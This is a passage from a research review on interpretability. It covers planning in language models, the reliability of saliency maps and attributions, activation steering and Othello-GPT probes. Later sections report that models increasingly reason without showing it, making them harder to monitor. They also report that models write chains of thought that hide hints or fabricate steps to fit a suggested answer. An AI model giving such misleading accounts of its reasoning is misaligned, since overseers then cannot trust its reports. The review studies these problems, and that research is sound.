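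In a last test, which needed no transcoder, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the preceding line. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. Even without the replacement, the model produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of lines, so there may have been little planning to detect. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

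Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already given the original line about the carrot to a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that represent a later word, where suppressing the feature removes that word and also changes the next word and at least one word in between. They found none in the couplet. Features related to "habit" began to matter only when the model was about to write the word.

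The same model did meet these conditions in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required the number 1 in its code. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, leave out the rule and fail the test. This looks like planning, but the conditions are less demanding than they seem, because replacing the comma with a bracket will probably change the rest of the line regardless of what the feature represents. Hanna and Ameisen's test with frozen features would be useful here.

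### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to call a plan. Maar and colleagues count a usable representation of the rhyme at the rhyme word as a plan, while Jacopin looked for one at the line break. Their measurements are compatible. Maar and colleagues found that edits at the rhyme word work in many models and edits at the line break work in very few, and Ma and Rui found the same. The models where line-break edits work are Gemma3 27B, in both studies, and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

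Model size probably matters, since all of Jacopin's models are small, and so is the one in which Nainani and colleagues found no plan for the couplet. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Gemma also has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but Gemma-3-12B has separate tokens too and shows no effect. Nobody seems to know what makes the two exceptions different.

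The studies used different tools, which could cause one to miss a plan that another would find. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which features had led to it. Jacopin had no such tracing tool for the open transcoders and picked features by the words they promote. That search tends to find features that act just before a word appears, so a negative result from it alone would be weak evidence. Jacopin also replaced all the activations, which does not depend on finding the right features, but did so in only one small model.

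The prompt may explain some of the remaining differences. Jacopin used four-line poems because the models rarely rhymed otherwise. But Nainani and colleagues used the same line about the carrot as Lindsey and colleagues and still found improvisation, so the wording of the prompt can't account for the difference between their results.

Hanna and Ameisen disagree more directly with Maar and colleagues about whether the words before a rhyme prepare for it. Maar and colleagues compared their lines with chance, which even slight preparation would beat. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines with each other but pushed the model towards the new rhyme in both cases, which could have hidden a small advantage of one line over the other. Most likely, many models prepare for a rhyme a little, but few do it as thoroughly as Haiku did for "rabbit".

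Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, it still receives the correct "an" from the text. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner has to continue with the box stuck. Reinforcement learning similarly makes a language model continue from its own output, so it might encourage planning. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores after instruction training, which is consistent with this idea but does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

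### Forming, following and evaluating a plan

Language models sometimes meet two of the three requirements that Bush and colleagues set for a planning agent. They form a plan, if a single future word counts as one, and they act on it. The evidence for both is causal in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets and in the article task, because editing the planned word changes the words that come before it.

No one has shown that a language model evaluates such plans. Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time, and suppressing one brought out the other. This resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban network, but the model could have had both words active without predicting how each line would turn out and comparing the results. The evidence for evaluation was weak in Sokoban too, and somewhat stronger in chess, where disrupting one continuation often made Leela favour another.

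*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined evaluation in written reasoning, where it is easier to see, using language models that played four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people do, and deeper search was not associated with better play after controlling for how many alternatives a model considered. These results give no reason to expect deep look-ahead in language models, although written reasoning is not internal planning.

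### How many steps fit in a single pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) designed a task that is closer to Sokoban than writing a couplet is. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several equally long branches leading out from a centre, and the name of one branch's endpoint. It must immediately name the first point on the way from the centre to that endpoint. Suppose the branches are 4–9–2, 7–1–5 and 3–8–6, and the target is 5. Nothing near the centre reveals which branch is correct, so the model has to find that 5 comes after 1 and that 1 comes after 7 to answer 7.

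A small transformer trained from scratch did detectably better than guessing on branches of up to three points. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did so on branches of up to five, and GPT-5.4 did so on branches of up to seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Models trained only on branches of six, seven or eight points never learned the task, but models trained on five could then solve some problems with up to eight. Discovering the procedure from right and wrong answers alone therefore seems harder than carrying it out. A model trained to write down the intermediate points quickly learned to follow branches of twenty.

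In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre, much as the Sokoban network extends some paths backward from a target. The researchers did not edit these representations, so the evidence for planning depends on the task's design, which leaves little room for shortcuts. The model also outputs only the first step, so the experiment does not show whether a stored route would guide later steps. The limit of seven applies to GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed.

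### Why unwritten reasoning is not enough

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models are solving more and more hard problems without showing their reasoning. A month earlier, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks advances in pretraining.

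Such reasoning makes models harder to supervise, but it need not involve planning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first work out that the state is Texas. This unwritten step leads to the present answer and does not require the model to represent anything it will write later. A hard mathematical problem could involve many such steps. To show planning, researchers would have to find a representation of a later step and show that editing it changes what the model does before it reaches that step. The newest models are worth testing this way because better unwritten reasoning could make plans longer and harder to notice, but the improvement is not evidence that they plan.

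### A changed finding

The finding from game agents partly carried over to language models. The experiments on Haiku and Qwen3 provide an existence proof like the one from chess, because they show that language models can represent a later word and choose earlier words to suit it. The plans researchers have confirmed this way are much shorter than the Sokoban network's and depend heavily on the task and the model. Nobody has shown that a language model compares one plan with another.

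Most of the open models in these studies are small by today's standards, and the two most informative tasks, rhymes and articles, require only modest planning. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a current frontier model plans several actions ahead when working as an agent.

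## How far saliency maps can be trusted, from Atari agents to large models

Probes and causal edits work best when researchers already have a good idea of what to look for, but saliency maps don't require this. They mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for an output, so anyone can look at one and form a theory about the network. That made them popular for explaining game agents, but it also led to most of the problems with them.

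### Three ways to draw a map

Suppose a network's output S depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the brightness of each pixel. A gradient map colours each input by how strongly S responds to a tiny change in it:

saliency of xᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

To make a perturbation map, researchers hide part of the input, by blurring it or painting over it, and measure how much the output changes. An attention map shows the weights that a transformer, or another network with attention, uses to combine information from different positions.

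The methods can disagree even about a trivial network. Take S = 3x₁ + x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, so S is 7. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient map ranks the first pixel higher. Setting each pixel to zero in turn lowers S by 3 and by 4, which ranks the second higher. Setting each pixel to 3 instead changes S by 6 and by 1, which ranks the first higher again. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, and a viewer can't tell from a map's colours which one it shows.

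### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A map can also fail to depend on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested for this by randomizing the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrawing the maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

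In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, although these networks had learned nothing general about what the images showed.

After heavy randomization, maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched the originals. The example above shows how this can happen. The products of gradient and input are 3 and 4 with the original weights, and −1 and 2 with random weights of −1 and 0.5. The second pixel still looks more important because it is brighter.

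### The optimistic case from Atari

A year earlier, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had argued that saliency maps could reveal a game agent's strategy. They found gradient maps of their agents hard to read, so they blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and calculated

saliency of the patch = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the patch blurred, and π is the list of outputs that the network converts into action probabilities. They chose blurring because a grey square would add edges and colours of its own.

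The formula counts every change in the outputs, including changes that don't affect the agent's choice. Suppose the outputs for up, stay and down are 4, 1 and 0, which gives "up" a probability of 94%. If blurring the ball lowers the first output to 3, the probability falls to 84% and the ball's saliency is 0.5. If blurring another patch raises all three outputs by 2, the probabilities stay the same, but that patch gets a saliency of 6.

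The maps still suggested things the researchers had not noticed by watching the agents play. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. To the researchers, it had seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But as it lined up the shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against a predictable opponent.

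They also ran a test with a known answer, training some agents to copy an expert while "hint pixels" at the top of the screen showed the expert's most likely action. Control agents were trained with random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents trained with real hints. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without maps, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. With maps, 58.1% did, though about a quarter still picked the agent that relied on the hints.

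In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency maps of a weak agent showed that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward function, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The reward function thus confirmed their hunch from the maps, but the interpretation of the Pong agent had no such check.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test the claims they base on saliency maps. They collected 46 such claims about Atari agents from 11 papers in a set of 90. All 46 equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were supported by further experimental evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver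 but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues argue that blurring or masking pixels is the wrong way to test such claims, because the claims are about balls, enemies and tunnels, and changing pixels produces images the game would never show. They therefore edited the game using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They first put each claim in the form "certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour." If such a claim is true, the saliency should follow the objects when they move. They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and drew gradient, blur and whole-object saliency maps of the edited scenes.

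A famous claim, based on saliency maps, is that strong Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. These agents knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall, and their maps highlight the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. It weakened with shifts to the left and strengthened with shifts to the right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore it.

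In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorized route. To test this, the researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

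The last claim was that the Amidar agent recognizes nearby enemies, because enemies appeared brighter on the saliency map when they were close. Atrey and colleagues reported no substantial relationship between brightness and distance over 1,000 frames. This slightly overstates their result, since one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, far too strong to be chance in that many frames. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. An observer could therefore have seen a real pattern in the original game and still been wrong about its cause.

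They concluded that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory, since the maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. The evidence supports this, although three hand-picked claims and two agents are too small and selective a sample to estimate how many other claims are false. The evidence also counts more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The map for Amidar highlighted the score, and the agent's rewards showed that the score did matter to it, but the map could not show how the agent used the score. A highlighted coin in CoinRun would have been just as ambiguous until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. The team that labelled directions in an earlier CoinRun agent did check its interpretation, by editing the network's weights.

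### Five methods on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five perturbation methods on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 frames from each game. Occlusion paints over a square of the frame. Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. RISE averages the effects of many random masks. LIME hides groups of similar pixels and fits a simple model to the results. SARFA is designed to count only changes specific to the chosen action.

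In the weight-randomization test, most methods produced maps that depended on what the agent had learned. Noise Sensitivity was the clear exception. Its formula sums over all actions, so its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer, which most directly influences the decision. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to that layer.

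LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. But the edges in a LIME map are the outlines of its pixel groups, which depend only on the image, so they are the same for a trained and a random network. The other two measures showed that the colours inside those outlines did change.

For the second test, the researchers covered the whole screen with either black or random pixels, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is accurate, the agent's original output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured two outputs, the estimated value of the situation and the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better, and includes only one of the three versions of LIME.

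| Method | Value, black | Value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion scores very well when the screen is hidden with black, but worse than a random map when it is hidden with random pixels. The version in the table also used black squares to make its maps. With grey squares, its value score under random pixels rose to 2.98, but its scores under black fell to about the level of a random map. The researchers had tried 4,918 parameter settings and found none that worked everywhere. A perturbation map seems to show how sensitive an agent is to one kind of perturbation, which may have little to do with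 its sensitivity to another. The scores also vary widely from frame to frame, so small differences in the table mean little.

### The dispute over attention

At around the same time, language researchers had a similar argument about whether attention weights show which words mattered to a model's prediction. An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, Σ λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ carries information from word i and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions. In the simplest case, two words have the same vector, so moving a weight of 0.9 from one to the other greatly changes the attention map without changing the layer's output.

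Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation, and that the existence of alternative weights proves less than it seems to. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and one with the ordinary variation between random seeds. Even where they could train a model to have misleading weights, those weights did poorly when transferred to a simple diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights captured something useful about the task.

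Both sides were partly right. Attention weights are not arbitrary, but they don't necessarily show which words mattered. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wanted to know which words mattered would use attention instead of saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. The dispute concerned small recurrent networks, and saliency methods turned out to have much the same problems in larger networks.

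### Attribution in language models

For text, a saliency map gives each token a score, usually called an attribution. The standard check is to mask the highest-scoring tokens, or keep only those, and see how the model's answer changes.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) did both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of the older methods it tested multiplies each input by its gradient. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the model scored 34.07 with this method's top tokens masked and 63.22 with them restored, so the tokens clearly mattered. On IMDb film reviews, the two scores were almost the same, at 82.65 and 84.34. Part of the reason must be that a film review expresses its opinion many times, so no small set of words is essential. But a better ranking of the words was possible, because the paper's own method, which carries the direction of the correct answer backward through the network,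 kept a large lead on the reviews while every other method got much worse.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces another new method, which links attributions into a graph to explain answers that involve several steps of reasoning. The paper tests it by deleting whole sentences from 500 examples on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Added to five existing methods, it improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and by up to 30%. The average improvement on mathematics problems was 16%. This consistency is good evidence that older methods leave out something important when a model reasons in steps. It shows that the new attributions predict the effects of deletion better, but not that they are right.

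Results are less encouraging on tests of whether the highest-scoring tokens are sufficient for the answer. *DePass* (2025) found that the methods it compared performed similarly on such a test, with attention slightly ahead. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also found no dominant method on Llama and Mistral models. Their own gradient method did well only on the opposite test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens.

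Huang and Chan also found a flaw in how earlier studies had compared methods. One popular test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A method whose scores average 0.8 then keeps four times as many tokens as one whose scores average 0.2, and can look better just because the model has more text. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.65, but with α = 2 they become 0.81 and 0.16, which average about 0.49.

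Methods that do equally well on such tests can still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) found this in small networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the location that a gradient map ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. Two other methods scored within 0.02 of the gradient map on this measure, but the three disagreed about which group of features mattered most.

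Attribution can also be applied to a model's internal features, where it should in principle be easier to check. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods' scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effect of adding each feature to the model's activations. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients, two standard attribution methods, had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect. They had no statistically significant correlation with whether the feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a linear probe predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

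### Images, and doubts about the tests

Large vision models have the same problems. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared how well saliency maps from models of different sizes picked out the relevant object, and found that larger models' maps were not consistently better.

Weight randomization has turned out to be harder to interpret than it first seemed. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and a related method kept an edge similarity of about 0.86 on two large image classifiers after full randomization, for the reason Huber and colleagues had given for LIME in Atari. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small vision transformer, reports a map that had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomized version, even though the most salient tenth of the image overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. Cosine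 similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6) have a similarity of 0.99 but different most salient pixels.

The result of a randomization test also depends on the images used. When a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a saliency map of almost any network tends to highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the 2018 test, passed this version. A method that fails a randomization test may therefore still be useful on some tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

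Deletion tests have a weakness specific to models that read tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes it in models trained on DNA. Replacing letters of a sequence with a placeholder can change how the model divides the sequence into tokens. For one model, masking 20 to 50 letters made the input 1.28 to 1.67 times as long in tokens. A drop in performance could then come from the lost evidence or from the unusual tokens. The same problem should arise with ordinary text when researchers delete characters or words rather than tokens.

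Much recent work on vision-language models consists of new methods and adapted tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) deletes parts of the image, or of both the image and the question, while keeping the model's written reasoning fixed. This isolates the effect of the input, but if the reasoning already contains the answer, the model may not need the image. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a model with a reward based on its saliency maps. The researchers then added noise to the images. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was on the foreground and less when it was on the background. This is better evidence than a convincing map because it directly tests which part of the image the model relies on.

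### Why no map can do everything

Some of these failures may be unavoidable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have learned to handle that kind of changed input. Gradients fail the first condition because the slope at one point may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. Perturbations fail the second unless the model saw masked text in training.

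Bilodeau and colleagues also proved in 2024 that no attribution method can have all the properties people intuitively want across broad classes of models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects such results to the more general problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. More observations of the same kind do not help in that case, so researchers have to restrict which explanations they accept or run experiments in which the explanations predict different results.

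### Dead salmon

The title of that paper refers to a brain-imaging study of 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The corresponding control for a neural network is to run the whole analysis on copies with random weights. If b of B random copies give a result at least as good as the trained network's, then

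p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 8 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 9/101, or about 0.09, which is too high to reject chance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The researchers applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer. Presumably a random network still passes on enough information about which words a review contains for a probe to classify it. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. These results make the chess probing result look stronger, since Jenner and colleagues also tested their probe on an untrained copy of Leela, where it did far worse.

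Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders and found that partly random versions scored nearly as well as trained ones on standard tests. The closest match came from the version whose feature directions could still move a little during training. With completely fixed random directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6, so the tests can detect a badly damaged autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

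### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which looks like a much better explanation than a saliency map. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many researchers treat it as an explanation, much as Atrey and colleagues estimated this for saliency maps. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%. These figures are approximate because the classification was automatic.

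Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by changing the model's input, much as they edit an Atari scene. They add a hint to the question, such as a statement that the answer is C, and check whether the model changes its answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In one study of two models from early 2025, described by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers caution that such tests can overstate the problem, and a chain of thought can leave things out and still describe part of the computation correctly.

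In another case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a misleading derivation that ended in 4. An attribution method applied to the model's internal features showed that it had worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

### Verdict on the warning and on the tests

Atrey and colleagues' work on Atari agents warned against taking a saliency map as an explanation without further evidence, and that warning has held up in large models. Results on reading comprehension and film reviews show that an attribution method can identify the words that matter in one task and be nearly useless in another. Methods that pass the same test can also disagree. Some newer methods clearly predict the effects of deletion better than older ones, so the warning does not mean that all maps are equally bad.

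Some of the tests behind the warning have held up better than others. Weight randomization is still an easy way to detect a method that ignores the network, but the result depends on the images and the similarity measure. Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the missing input, as they did in Atari. Editing the scene has the fewest of these problems because it tests the claim someone wants to make, but it requires a precise, testable claim and a way to make the edit. Robotics researchers already do this when they swap camera angles, and in text it requires little more than changing a sentence. But nobody seems to have collected the claims that papers base on language model attributions and tested them as Atrey and colleagues did.

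## Research methods that moved between game agents and language models

A method can be useful in language models even if the finding it first produced in a game agent does not hold for them. For example, researchers tried redirecting a maze-solving agent's behaviour by changing its activations, and shortly afterwards tried the same method on GPT-2.

### Eleven channels for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the upper right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and predicted the network's choice from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared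 with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance to it from that square was shorter, even after they controlled for the number of steps.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers looked through these grids and found 11 channels that are most active where the cheese is. To check whether the agent uses them, they replaced the activations of all 11 with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

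They then set one activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 activations in the whole layer, to a high value at a place of their choosing. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated for each square of the maze

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct steps on the direct path to that square. In 13 by 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

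Increasing P from 0.647 to 0.695 roughly doubles the agent's chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%. But each average includes squares the agent would have passed anyway on its way to the corner, and the edits worked worst for squares far from that route. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

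A second technique required no knowledge of the channels. The researchers ran the network at the start of a maze with the cheese and again without it, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the upper right corner attracted the agent to that corner, while subtracting it did nothing.

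Subtracting the cheese vector probably keeps the rest of the network from detecting the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the effect was often the same as if the network could not detect cheese at that spot. This would also explain why adding the vector changes nothing when the maze already contains the cheese. If the vector measured how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding it should have increased the attraction.

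### From the maze to GPT-2

Three of the maze researchers also worked on the language-model version, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) present in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The maze experiments came first, although the paper about them appeared two months later. The general idea is older than both. Researchers had made generated faces smile by adding a vector in 2016, and in 2022 others had used gradient descent to find vectors that steer a language model. Turner and colleagues needed no such search, because they computed their vector from a single pair of prompts:

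h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h stands for the activations entering one layer as the model reads the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the same layer for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and c sets the strength. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the love vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

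Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of the model's outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The gains were smaller when the researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge whether outputs were about a given topic. Steering then increased relevance by 5–20% for every topic except art, where it failed. Steering appeared less effective at reducing toxicity in newer models. The toxicity score of Meta's OPT fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its text became noticeably less fluent. LLaMA-3's score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

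In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair with an average over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. Averaging should cancel out whatever is specific to one pair. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Maar and colleagues later used much the same formula, at a single token, to make models switch from one rhyme to another.

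### How well steering works now

Early results with steering vectors encouraged many people, but later ones have been disappointing. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this change and notes that a vector's effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. It examines whether researchers can predict which vectors will work, for instance by checking how clearly the activations for positive and negative examples separate. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the same vector can work on some inputs and have a weak or opposite effect on others. As its title indicates, steering can also cause broad misbehaviour.

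*Steering off Course* (2025) tested three methods related to activation addition, but not activation addition itself, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many showed no improvement, and steering sometimes made performance worse. The original studies of these methods had each used only a handful of models.

Turner's later project also ended in a negative result. Turner and Kurzeja trained steering vectors that raised early Gemini 1.5 models' scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Prompting worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the vectors could not beat it, so the pair stopped the project. They caution that TruthfulQA may not measure truthfulness well, so the result is hard to generalize. Turner still expects steering to have targeted uses.

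Larger models may be harder to steer. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes small tests in which the range of usable steering strengths shrank as models grew. The evidence is thin, but this would be a serious limitation if the pattern held for frontier models. However, Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the performance of light fine-tuning by steering with carefully selected features. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) consider the practical generality of steering vectors poorly understood, which still seems fair three years after steering vectors were tested on GPT-2.

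Adding vectors to activations has therefore become a standard way to test what a representation does, but it does not control models reliably. There was already some evidence of this in the maze agent, where each of the two vectors worked in only one direction.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

The probing experiments on Othello-GPT did not show whether the network uses the board state that the probes decoded from its activations. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations to represent a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

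The edit matters because a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so it might work out the board from a record of the moves. A control experiment already made this unlikely to fully explain the probe's accuracy, since the same kind of probe got 26.2% of squares wrong on an untrained network, far more than on the trained one. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" removed most of the remaining doubt. They are over 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards, and adding or subtracting their directions changes the predicted moves in the same way as the original edits.

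Even 99% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because most of a board is easy to guess from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a board on which no disc is ever flipped, and calculates how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe achieves:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (best possible accuracy − baseline)

For example, if the baseline were right about 87.5% of squares, a probe with 99% accuracy would recover 11.5 of the possible 12.5 percentage points, or 92%. The linear probe's actual result was also 92%. The network therefore tracks flips, which are the hard part of following an Othello game.

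Othello-GPT represents each square separately, but other networks may divide a board differently. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a task with explicit constraints on groups of cells and found a representation organized around those groups. Probing only for the contents of single cells could miss it. Researchers still use Othello-GPT to develop better probes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for what the separate probes for each square have in common, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) tries to detect rule violations.

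### Seven language models learn Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello moves, once from scratch and once from its pretrained weights. After training on the full set of random games, every version predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. On the smaller set of human games, error rates were 3.3–13.7%. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, error rates on human games rose to 22–37%.

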